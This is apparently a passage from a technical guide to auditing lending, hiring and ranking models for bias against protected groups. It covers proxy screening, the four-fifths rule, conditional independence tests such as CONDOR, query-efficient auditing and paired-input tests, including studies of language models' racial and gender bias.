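The first covariance measures how decisions vary with true group membership among people with the same imputed probability. The second measures how decisions vary with the imputed probability among people in the same group. If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The auditor uses the labelled sample to check the signs.

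The table applies this to the town, where each person in the south has a 90% probability of belonging to B and each person in the north has a 10% probability. All gaps are in percentage points.

| What drives approvals | True gap | Gap if address is the label | Weighted estimate | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 16 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Group membership, through other inputs | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 16 |
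| Both, contributing equally | 16 | 16.4 | 13.1 | 20.5 |

The bounds can fail if the two effects oppose each other, for example if the model penalises the south but favours members of B within each neighbourhood. The labelled sample would usually show this, but it could give the wrong sign if the volunteers differ from other applicants.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict whether people vote. They used 150,000 voters in each of six states and assumed the auditor knew the race of only 1,500. The true gap fell within the bounds every time, allowing for sampling error. The bounds were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method that often did not show which group was worse off. If a lender can persuade 1,500 customers to state their race, using this method seems better than analyzing only those customers and discarding everyone else's records.

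### Screening one input at a time

The auditor can use the same labels to examine the model's inputs before querying it. Nirek Sharma proposes a distributional proxy test for this purpose. Sharma's employer, the lending company Upstart, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

The auditor divides an input's values into regions, such as individual occupations or tenths of the income distribution, then calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group. If the highest share reaches a threshold T, the input counts as a proxy.

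A fixed threshold such as 95% would treat small groups differently from large ones. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence instead. Let π be the group's share of all applicants, and let B (a number here, not group B) be how many times more common the region must be among members than among non-members. Bayes' rule says that the odds of membership within the region are B times the overall odds, π/(1 − π). Converting those odds to a share gives

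T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the threshold T is 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants. For a group that makes up 3%, T is 0.57/1.54, or about 37%. Keeping the threshold at 95% for the smaller group would require a B of about 614, so an input could strongly indicate membership in that group and still pass.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants belong to such a group, and 20 of the 50 people in one occupation are members. Their share is 40%, which is above the 37% threshold but far below 95%. But with only 50 people, the true share could plausibly be as low as 29%. Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of the plausible range with T, so an auditor who follows this advice would need more data before flagging the occupation. Testing many regions also produces some high shares by chance, so relying on very small regions is risky.

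Correlation can miss a revealing region because it measures only whether the input tends to rise or fall with membership. If members cluster in the middle of the input's range, their average may equal everyone else's, and the correlation is then zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about membership. It can detect any pattern, but it averages over everyone, so a region that contains few people contributes little.

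Sharma compared the measures on 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the group. For one input, group members clustered in a narrow band near the middle. Group members' highest share in any region was 86%, above the threshold of 83%, but the correlation was only 0.02. Another input had a revealing value that only 1% of people had. Group members' highest share was 85%, but mutual information was 0.012, compared with 0.263 for an input that rose steadily with membership and reached a similar share.

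Mutual information can mislead a reviewer. In one set of census data, being born in the United States had more mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than being born in China did. Yet only 1% of the US-born people in the dataset belonged to that group, compared with 98% of those born in China. Birth in the United States scored higher because it was so common and made membership in the group less likely.

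Choosing B is a policy decision, and 19 is only an example. Sharma suggests calculating the implied B for inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, and using those values as reference points. A lender that flags an input can remove it or, as Sharma also proposes, adjust it so that it carries less information about the group.

Imputed labels pull every region's share towards the average. Suppose half of all applicants belong to the group, and the imputation gives members a probability of 0.9 and non-members 0.1. A region whose true share is 95% will then appear to have 86%, so the auditor should lower the threshold to match. This adjustment fails if the input also helped to produce the labels. An auditor therefore can't properly test postcode with BISG labels, and should save any self-reported or linked labels for that test.

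### Screening all the inputs together

Each input can pass this test on its own even when the inputs together reveal the group. The bell-curve example from the first section has 100 inputs and two equally large groups. Among people in the top tenth of any one input, about 59% belong to the group with the higher average, far below the 95% threshold. When all 100 inputs are combined into one score, about 99% of the people in the top tenth of that score belong to that group.

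To measure this joint capacity, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the forbidden feature from everything the vendor's model receives:

1. Collect applicants with reliable labels and set aside perhaps 30% of them.
2. Train a flexible classifier, such as a collection of decision trees, on the rest. For résumés, use a classifier that reads text.
3. Score the people set aside, measure the AUC, and apply the distributional proxy test to the scores.
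4. Repeat with only the allowed factors.

The last step measures how much of the inputs' ability to predict race comes from those the specification permits. If income, debts and repayment history alone give an AUC of 0.65 but all the inputs give 0.90, most of the information about race comes from the other inputs. The auditor can then remove inputs in batches to find which ones carry it. Removing them one at a time may not lower the AUC, because the remaining inputs carry the same information.

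BISG labels also make this test less reliable when postcode is an input. The classifier can learn to reproduce part of the BISG formula, so its accuracy will be a poor measure of how well the inputs predict actual race. The test covers only the inputs the auditor can see, so it may miss information about race in any extra data the vendor's model looks up about each applicant.

A high AUC shows that the inputs contain information about group membership that the vendor's model could use, but not that the model uses it. A low AUC is more reassuring because it suggests the inputs contain little of this information, though a better classifier might still find some. The auditor can use the results to decide which inputs to change first when querying the model, and how closely to look at small groups such as the 50 people in one occupation.

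## Testing whether outputs depend on the forbidden feature

Once auditors have group labels and a record of the model's decisions, they can test whether the decisions depend on group membership. The simplest test compares the groups' overall approval rates.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the most favoured group's rate. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to investigate.

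Small samples often produce low ratios by chance, so auditors also check statistical significance. For groups A and B with selection rates s and sizes n, the usual test statistic is

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If a model recommends 18 of 30 people from A and 12 of 30 from B, the ratio is only 0.67, but z is 1.55. With twice as many people and the same rates, z is 2.19, and the result counts as adverse impact.

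The rule allows a larger gap between groups when most people succeed than when few do. A lender that approves 75% of A and 61% of B passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it refuses 140 more people per 1,000 in B than in A. An employer that hires 5% of A and 3.9% of B fails with a ratio of 0.78, although the difference is only 11 people per 1,000. A limit in percentage points, such as the 3 points in the specification above, therefore suits a lender better.

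### One vendor's results, pooled and by position

The level at which auditors apply the rule can determine the result. The best evidence comes from the Stanford-led hiring study mentioned earlier, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications.

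Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every group passed the four-fifths rule comfortably. The researchers then applied the rule to each position separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

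| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group members who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had used the most favoured group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

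Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

Pooling hides these disparities because they can cancel out. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's for finance jobs, but 40% of group A's and 80% of group B's for warehouse jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the tool recommends 60% of each group overall. US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, yet Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to merge data across positions and employers. An employer that buys a tool should ask for results from its own positions, since these may differ greatly from the results of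 a vendor's pooled audit.

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets a stricter cut-off when there are more tests, so that on average at most 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. This reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. Chance could therefore explain most of the original flags for Hispanic applicants.

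The study probably missed some disparities, because only about 40% of applicants had stated their race and the smallest positions were excluded. Even the positions that were included may have too little data to detect a disparity. Suppose a model recommends 60% of 300 white applicants, and its true rate for Black applicants is 48%. With 30 Black applicants, z will reach 1.96 only about a quarter of the time.

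These results do not show that the models used proxies for race. The games contain no obvious demographic information, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who was suited to each job, so they could not compare equally suitable applicants.

### Comparing people with the same allowed factors

To make such a comparison, an auditor tests for conditional independence. If R is the model's output, the statement Z ⊥ R | X means that R is independent of the forbidden feature Z given the allowed factors X. In symbols,

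P(R | X, Z) = P(R | X).

Once we know an applicant's allowed factors, learning their group should not change our prediction of the model's decision.

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, where income is the only allowed factor:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
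|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a lender approves half of the men and half of the women who apply, so the selection-rate ratio is 1. At every income level, though, it approves men 20 percentage points more often. The overall rates match only because the women in this example have higher incomes. Conversely, a lender could approve people with the same income at the same rate, whatever their group, and still approve a smaller share of a poorer group.

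The test is simple when there are only a few income bands. The auditor calculates the gap between men's and women's approval rates in each band and averages the gaps. The auditor then shuffles the sex labels within each band and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real average is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, approvals depend on sex even among people in the same band.

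The auditor must also decide how to weight the bands. Ghassemi and colleagues consider weighting them equally, by each band's share of all applicants, or by the average of its share of all men and its share of all women. Equal weights give a small band of unusual applicants as much influence as a large band. The choice makes no difference in the example above because the gap is 20 points in every band.

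Wide income bands can cause false alarms. Suppose a model approves 50% of people in the lower half of a band and 70% in the upper half, regardless of group. If 70% of group A but only 30% of group B are in the upper half, the model approves 64% of A and 56% of B. The 8-point gap comes entirely from differences in income within the band. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each, and with ten allowed factors almost nobody has an exact match.

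### How CONDOR works

When the allowed factors are continuous or numerous, tests remove their influence statistically instead of sorting people into bands. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, CONDOR. CONDOR needs only each person's allowed factors, group label and rank in the model's output, so the auditor does not have to query the model.

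1. **Measure similarity.** For every pair of people, calculate how similar they are in allowed factors, in group membership and in rank. For n people, this gives three n × n tables of numbers, K_X, K_Z and K_R. A common formula for numerical data gives 1 for identical people and values closer to 0 as they differ more.
2. **Remove what X explains.** Calculate M = I − K_X(K_X + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant, 0.001 by default. Replace K_Z with M K_Z M and K_R with M K_R M. This subtracts the patterns in group membership and rank that one could predict from people with similar allowed factors.
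3. **Compare the remainders.** Convert both tables of remaining similarities into distances and centre them so that every row and column averages zero. Then calculate their distance correlation, which is high if people who still differ in group membership also tend to differ in rank. The result is a score between 0 and 1.
4. **Find out what chance would produce.** Fit a model that predicts Z from X, and use it to draw new group labels for everyone. Recalculate the score, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the real one.

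If 45% of applicants with a certain income and debt belong to group B, the fourth step gives each applicant with that income and debt a 45% chance of being labeled B. The new labels are still linked to income but have no other link to the ranking. If 12 of the 1,000 artificial scores match or exceed the real one, the p-value is 0.012.

Unlike ordinary correlation, the score can detect curved relationships and interactions. But it has no natural unit, and Ferrara and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets. The specification sets a limit in percentage points, so the lender's auditor would still need to estimate the gap in approvals.

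Doubling the number of people also multiplies the computing time by about eight. Testing the 12,200 applicants in the lender's original plan would take about 1,800 times as long as testing 1,000, unless the auditor used the approximations the researchers suggest.

### CONDOR's results against older tests

Ferrara and colleagues compared CONDOR with three older tests. KCI removes X the same way CONDOR does but measures the remaining association differently. Partial distance correlation removes X directly from the distances, and conditional mutual information estimates how much information Z adds about the ranking once X is known.

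They first created artificial groups of 1,000 people and ranked them by a mixture of merit and group membership. The share of the score that came from group membership, β, ranged from 0 to 1. A good test should find dependence when β is above 0 and none when β is 0. CONDOR did this in both versions of the experiment, one with 5 allowed factors and 2 forbidden features and the other with 10 and 5. Conditional mutual information did about as well. KCI gave two false alarms in the larger version, and partial distance correlation reported dependence in nearly every setting.

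The researchers repeated the experiment with real people's characteristics, using 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset and 48,842 people from a census income dataset. CONDOR, KCI and partial distance correlation showed stronger evidence of dependence as β rose, but conditional mutual information did not. When the researchers replaced the forbidden feature with random numbers, KCI and partial distance correlation still detected dependence, but CONDOR did not. CONDOR's main advantage on the real data was therefore fewer false alarms.

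This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the article gives p-values for each setting rather than the share of false alarms over many repeated datasets. It therefore doesn't establish that CONDOR's false-alarm rate is 5%. The article also says both that X is unrelated to Z and that X contains all the information about Z in a setting where KCI supposedly failed. The correct test result depends on which description is true.

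### Reading two tests together

CONDOR comes with a guide to what may have caused the result. The auditor also runs an ordinary test of whether Z and R are independent overall, then looks up the combination:

| | Independent given X | Dependent given X |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent overall** | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| **Dependent overall** | Indirect influence, through X | Direct influence |

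The reading assumes that X affects the ranking, that the ranking does not affect X, and that nothing else in the analysis causes Z. Ferrara and colleagues offer a proof that, under these assumptions, the top-right combination cannot occur.

The loan example is a counterexample. It satisfies the three assumptions, yet approval is independent of sex overall and depends on it at every income level. The proof treats independence as evidence that no causal path connects Z and R. In the loan example, a path through income favours women, a direct path favours men, and the two cancel exactly. Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation can easily look like independence in a limited sample. An auditor who finds independence overall but dependence within income levels should investigate, since a lender could produce this pattern by adjusting its approvals to equalise the overall rates.

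"Direct influence" also needs careful interpretation when the forbidden feature is not an input. The lender's model never receives race, so any dependence that remains after removing X must come through other inputs. The cause might be a proxy, such as postcode, or a legitimate factor that the auditor left off the list. When Ferrara and colleagues applied the method to five real datasets, it classed most features as having no influence, but it classed race as a direct influence in the census dataset. The "ranking" there was people's recorded income, so the finding is about the census data rather than a vendor's model, and factors missing from the data could explain it.

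### Conditioning on too much or too little

As the town example showed, a test will not detect the use of a proxy that is on the list of allowed factors, and CONDOR has the same limitation. If X almost determines Z, the labels drawn in the fourth step will nearly match the real ones, so the artificial scores will be close to the real score however strongly the model relies on the proxy.

A partial proxy makes the test weaker. Nine in ten people in the north of the town belong to A, so an auditor who compares neighbours there has few members of B to compare with members of A. Detecting a gap of a given size then takes about 2.8 times as many people as it would with evenly mixed groups. Before relying on a pass, an auditor should check how well the allowed factors predict group membership, as described in the last section.

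Leaving out an allowed factor causes the opposite error. Suppose a model uses income and debt, but the auditor has data only on income. Among people with the same income, 60% of A and 40% of B have low debt. If the model approves 90% of people with low debt and 50% of those with high debt, it approves 74% of A and 66% of B. The auditor sees an 8-point gap, even though the model treats people with the same income and debt identically.

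The gap equals the difference in how common low debt is (20 points) multiplied by low debt's effect on approval (40 points). An auditor can use this calculation to check a vendor's explanation. If the vendor attributes an 8-point gap to a factor that raises approval by 10 points, that factor would have to be 80 points more common in one group than in the other.

If auditors cannot see all the factors, they may be able to use outcomes instead. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) starts from the idea that a ranker who cares only about results should put the candidates with the best expected results first. If lower-ranked men regularly do better than the women just above them, swapping their places would improve the ranking, which suggests a bias against men. The paper reports this pattern in a LinkedIn algorithm that decided whom to notify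 about jobs. The algorithm's internal scores confirmed that it underestimated men relative to women.

This test can miss small biases, because a slightly penalised candidate may still be better than the next one down. A ranker can also pass while using group membership if this improves its predictions, but the lender is forbidden to use it. A model that accurately predicts default by using address as a proxy for race could pass. The outcome test can reveal some unfair rankings, but passing it doesn't show that the lender's model avoids proxies.

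### Why no test works without assumptions

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on all conditional tests. If X is continuous and a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, then it will also detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than flagging one model in twenty at random.

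In an example from *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025), the thirtieth decimal place of X affects both Z and R, and nothing else connects them. Z and R are then independent given X. But an auditor who doesn't know to look at that digit will see that Z and R are correlated and wrongly conclude that X does not explain the correlation. For every case of real dependence, there is a case like this that looks the same at the available sample size, so a test that never raises too many false alarms in such cases cannot detect the real dependence.

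Most practical tests guarantee only that, for any given distribution, the false-alarm rate will eventually fall to 5% as the sample grows. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that no such test can eventually detect every dependence, but it also constructs one that eventually detects any dependence above a threshold chosen in advance. That test suits an auditor who has specified the smallest effect that matters, although the guarantee doesn't give the number of applicants needed.

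Auditors can avoid the impossibility result by making an assumption that rules out the hidden-digit cases:

- If X takes only a few values, they can test within each value, as in the loan example.
- If they know exactly how Z depends on X, they can generate artificial labels that are correct, and CONDOR's fourth step becomes exact.
- They can assume that people with nearly the same X have nearly the same chances. This is plausible for incomes of $50,000 and $50,010, unless the model has a sharp cut-off between them.
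- They can assume a general shape, as *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) proposes, for example that the share of applicants from A never falls as income rises.

Lenders need not worry much about tiny differences in income, such as those in the thirtieth decimal place. The practical difficulty, according to He and colleagues, is estimating how Z and R depend on X, since errors in these estimates can look like dependence.

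A simple test that Shah and Peters propose can raise a false alarm if its predictions are inaccurate. The auditor predicts both approval and group membership from X, then multiplies each person's two residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. An average product far from zero suggests that approval and group membership are related even after accounting for X. But if both sets of predictions are typically wrong by 10 percentage points, in the same direction for the same people, the average product will be about 0.01 even when no such relationship exists. With 500 applicants, that gives a z of only about 1, but with 10,000 it gives about 4.4. Collecting more data without improving the predictions makes a false alarm more likely.

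The average product can also miss a real effect, for example if the model favours A at low incomes and B at high ones. More flexible tests such as KCI can detect such effects, but He and colleagues found that tuning them to be more sensitive tended to produce more false alarms.

In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) suggest a remedy that suits lenders well. The false signal depends on the product of the two prediction errors, so making either prediction much more accurate reduces it. A lender may know the race of only a few thousand applicants, but it has the decisions and allowed factors for every applicant. It can use the records without race labels to learn how approval depends on X, and save the labelled ones for the test.

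An auditor can check the whole procedure by running it on artificial labels that depend on X but have no other connection to the decisions. If the procedure reports dependence much more than 5% of the time, it needs fixing before anyone accuses the vendor. Purely random labels, like those in the CONDOR experiment, are a weaker check because they have no link to X for the procedure to remove.

### Sample size and repeated tests

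Comparing people with similar allowed factors takes more data than comparing overall rates, because the groups differ in those factors. In the loan example, most high earners are women and most low earners are men. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the auditor weights each income band by its share of all applicants, estimating the average gap within bands takes about 27% more applicants than estimating the overall gap with the same precision. The lender's 6,100 applicants per group would become about 7,700. Adding more allowed factors would usually increase the number further.

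Lenders also receive applications continuously, so they may be tempted to repeat the test each month and stop when the result is significant, which raises the false-alarm rate. With ten equally spaced tests on a growing dataset, even a fair model has about a 19% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. One solution is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% among them, so that each of twelve monthly tests uses a threshold of about 0.4%.

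Testing by betting lets the auditor check the results as often as they like. Suppose the auditor collects pairs of applicants with the same allowed factors, one from group A and one from group B, where the model approved only one. If the model treats the groups alike, the approved applicant is equally likely to come from either. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, for each pair, bets 20% of the current total that the approved applicant is from group A. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8.

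Against a fair model, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair and flag the model if the total reaches $20. If A wins 60% of the pairs, reaching $20 takes about 150 pairs on average.

Exact matches are rare, so the auditor usually has to estimate how Z depends on X. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) explains why this is riskier when testing continues indefinitely. Any error in the estimate gives the auditor a small edge, and enough bets will turn that edge into a large profit against a fair model. The paper proposes adjusting the payoffs to compensate. This greatly reduced false alarms in its experiments, but it can't guarantee the 5% limit when the relationship is estimated. A lender that monitors a model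 for years should therefore keep updating its estimate and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### Choosing queries to save cost

If the vendor charges for each query, the auditor can save money by choosing carefully which cases to submit. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called BAFA, which estimates how much the model's AUC differs between two groups.

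The auditor first queries the vendor's model on a small, balanced sample, then trains two surrogate models that roughly reproduce the scores seen so far. One surrogate makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible, so their gaps give a range for the true gap. The auditor then queries the cases on which the surrogates disagree most, retrains the surrogates, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

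The researchers tested BAFA on a hate-speech detector in which they had planted a large bias, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to identify people's occupations from biographies. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

| Model | Target error in AUC gap | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
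|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, true gap about 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector, true gap about 0.14 | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, true gap about 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, true gap about 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row is the most favourable result, and the stratified figure is very uncertain (95% interval 1,268 to 7,652). Much of the reduction came from the surrogates rather than the choice of queries, since training the same kind of surrogates on a stratified sample took 457 queries. We learn little from the last row, because an auditor who guessed that GPT-4.1-mini had no gap would have been within 0.05 of the truth.

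A real auditor would not know to stop at 144 queries. Hartmann and colleagues could measure the error because they knew the true gap. An auditor would have only the range from the surrogates, which could be wrong if the surrogates cannot imitate the vendor's model well.

BAFA reduces the number of queries needed, but it still requires group labels. Each experiment had labels and correct answers for about 50,000 cases, which may be harder for a lender to obtain than the model's scores. The AUC gap also misses some violations. If a model subtracted 0.1 from the score of everyone in group B, the ranking within each group would stay the same, so the gap would not change. A lender would need to adapt BAFA to estimate the difference in approvals between groups instead.

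*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a way to estimate that kind of difference, measured as the largest gap in average outputs between any two groups. The method learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another, without training a copy of the model. These "bias probes" are different from the probes defined earlier. A variant still works if the vendor alters some answers to hide a gap, provided that the chance of altering each comparison stays below one half. It would not work against the dishonest developer described earlier, who could replace every answer.

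## Changing one thing in the input and comparing the outputs

A dependence test uses applications as they were submitted. If approval rates still differ between groups after the auditor accounts for the allowed factors, the cause may be a proxy or a legitimate factor that the auditor has no data on. An auditor who can send the model new cases can distinguish between these explanations with a paired input test. Both versions of an application share every missing factor, so a consistent difference between their outputs must come from what the auditor changed.

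### Running a paired test

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a model that screens résumés responds to women's names.

1. Choose the cue and several examples of it. A single pair of names won't do, because names also suggest age and social class.
2. Take real résumés and write two versions of each that differ only in the name.
3. Send every version as a separate query, with the same instructions and settings.
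4. Count the pairs in which the model accepts only the woman and the pairs in which it accepts only the man.

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same résumé can get a yes once and a no the next time. If a model accepts a résumé 90% of the time, two identical submissions will get different decisions 18% of the time. On average, this noise flips pairs equally often in both directions, so the auditor compares the number of flips in each direction instead of counting them all. Sending each version several times and averaging the results also reduces the noise, but the auditor usually learns more by using those queries on new résumés.

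McNemar's test checks whether the flips are lopsided. Suppose the model gives both versions the same decision in 940 of 1,000 pairs, accepts only the woman in 42 and accepts only the man in 18. The acceptance rates then differ by 24 in 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. If the name had no effect, the 60 flips should split roughly like 60 coin tosses. With b flips one way and c the other, the test statistic is

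χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (42 − 18)² / 60 = 9.6,

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The 940 pairs that agree drop out.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had instead sent 1,000 women's résumés and 1,000 different men's résumés, and the model had accepted 70% of the women's and 67.6% of the men's, the p-value would be about 0.25. The auditor would need roughly seven times as many résumés to measure the gap as precisely as with pairs.

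Suppose the auditor tested 20 cues, including the name. Under the Bonferroni correction, also used for the lender's monthly tests, each cue needs a p-value of at most 5%/20, or 0.0025. The result above narrowly passes using the approximate formula, but an exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.0027, which fails. The auditor should test the name again on new pairs.

Starting with enough pairs is better. If the model's output changes in about 10% of pairs, and the auditor wants to detect effects as small as 3 percentage points at the lender's error rates, testing one cue takes about 1,700 pairs. If the auditor tests 20 cues, each needs about 2,750 pairs.

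Some models react to almost any edit. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language models used to retrieve job candidates could be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. The auditor should therefore include neutral edits, such as replacing one typically male name with another. If these edits flip as many decisions as changing the applicant's sex does, the model is fragile, and the flips caused by changing sex are evidence that it responds to sex only if they consistently go in the same direction.

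### When the forbidden feature is not an input

The lender can't test race this way. Race isn't an input to its model, so two applications that differ only in race give the model identical inputs. The test would find no flips, whatever proxies the model uses. The hospital doesn't have this problem, because its auditor can add an order for a blood culture to a patient's record.

The lender's auditor could change the postcode instead, but the score may barely move if occupation and shopping habits carry the same information about race. Adler and colleagues therefore remove the traces of a feature from all the other inputs before they query the model.

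For a numerical input, their method gives every group the same distribution while keeping each person's rank within their group. Suppose someone at the 30th percentile of income in group A earns $52,000, and someone at the 30th percentile in group B earns $40,000. Both get the midpoint, $46,000. After the auditor does this at every percentile, income no longer reveals anyone's group, but richer members of each group still have higher incomes than poorer ones.

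For a categorical input, the method reassigns as few people as possible so that each category contains the same share of every group. In the town described earlier, where 90% of A and 10% of B live in the north, it would give 40% of A a southern address and 40% of B a northern one, leaving half of each group in the north.

The auditor then sends the altered cases to the unchanged model and measures how much its accuracy drops. This measure is noisy if the model wasn't very accurate to begin with, as Adler and colleagues found with a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. Comparing the new outputs with the model's original outputs worked better.

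Adler and colleagues created a number A, a second number equal to 2A and a third equal to −A, then trained a decision tree that used only A. A simpler, older auditing method correctly found that the tree ignored the second number. But removing the second number's traces also scrambled A, which cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to 53%, barely better than guessing. In the same way, an auditor can detect the influence of race on a model that never receives it. On census data, removing the traces of sex changed 13% of a decision tree's income predictions, and removing those of race changed 8%.

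These figures include influence through legitimate inputs. If incomes differ by race, equalising them will change the outputs of a model that uses only income. A lender that allows income as a factor could leave incomes unchanged and equalise the other inputs among people with similar incomes. The method also needs reliable group labels, since it adjusts each person's data according to their group.

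Because the method adjusts each input separately, it can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of employment. A model trained on real applicants may give such a case an arbitrary score, which the auditor could mistake for the influence of race. To reduce this risk, the auditor can train a classifier to tell altered cases from real ones and discard the altered cases it easily identifies.

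Adler and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They could not query it, so they trained a decision tree and a support vector machine to imitate its risk categories, using race as one of the inputs. Both models were about 63% accurate. Removing race and its traces from the inputs lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the support vector machine's by only 6. Because two equally accurate imitations gave such different results, the exercise reveals little about how much COMPAS itself depends on race.

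### Cues in text

When the input is text, an auditor can change names, pronouns, dialect or affiliations directly. Dialect, for example, can reveal a writer's race without anyone mentioning it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models to judge the writers of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English.

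The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7% of these writers and 62.1% of writers of standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of writers of African American English and 22.8% of writers of standard English. Neither Appalachian English nor random errors in the text produced effects that could explain these results.

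The newest of these models was GPT-4, so the figures are out of date, but one finding still matters for anyone planning an audit. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, but the top adjectives were all negative when only dialect indicated race. An auditor who just asks a model directly about a group could miss these negative associations.

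Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version with unrelated tweets by Black and white writers. Translated pairs isolate the effect of grammar and vocabulary, but real applicants who write in different dialects often write about different subjects too. A test that holds the subject fixed may underestimate how differently a model treats those applicants.

The rest of the prompt matters as much as the cue. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) sent models IT workers' résumés with names and pronouns that indicated race and sex, along with instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

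With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. For the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Every bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing all the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

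Part of the increase may be a ceiling effect. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. At 40%, more candidates are near the cut-off, so a small shift in scores changes more decisions. But if scores follow a bell curve, the same shift would change only about 1.8 times as many decisions at 40% as at 87%. That could turn a gap of 2 points into one of about 4, so the realistic prompt must also have made the model respond more strongly to race.

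Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before deciding removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This pattern would be hard to predict from the wording of the prompts, so an employer should test the exact prompt it uses, and test again if it changes the instructions.

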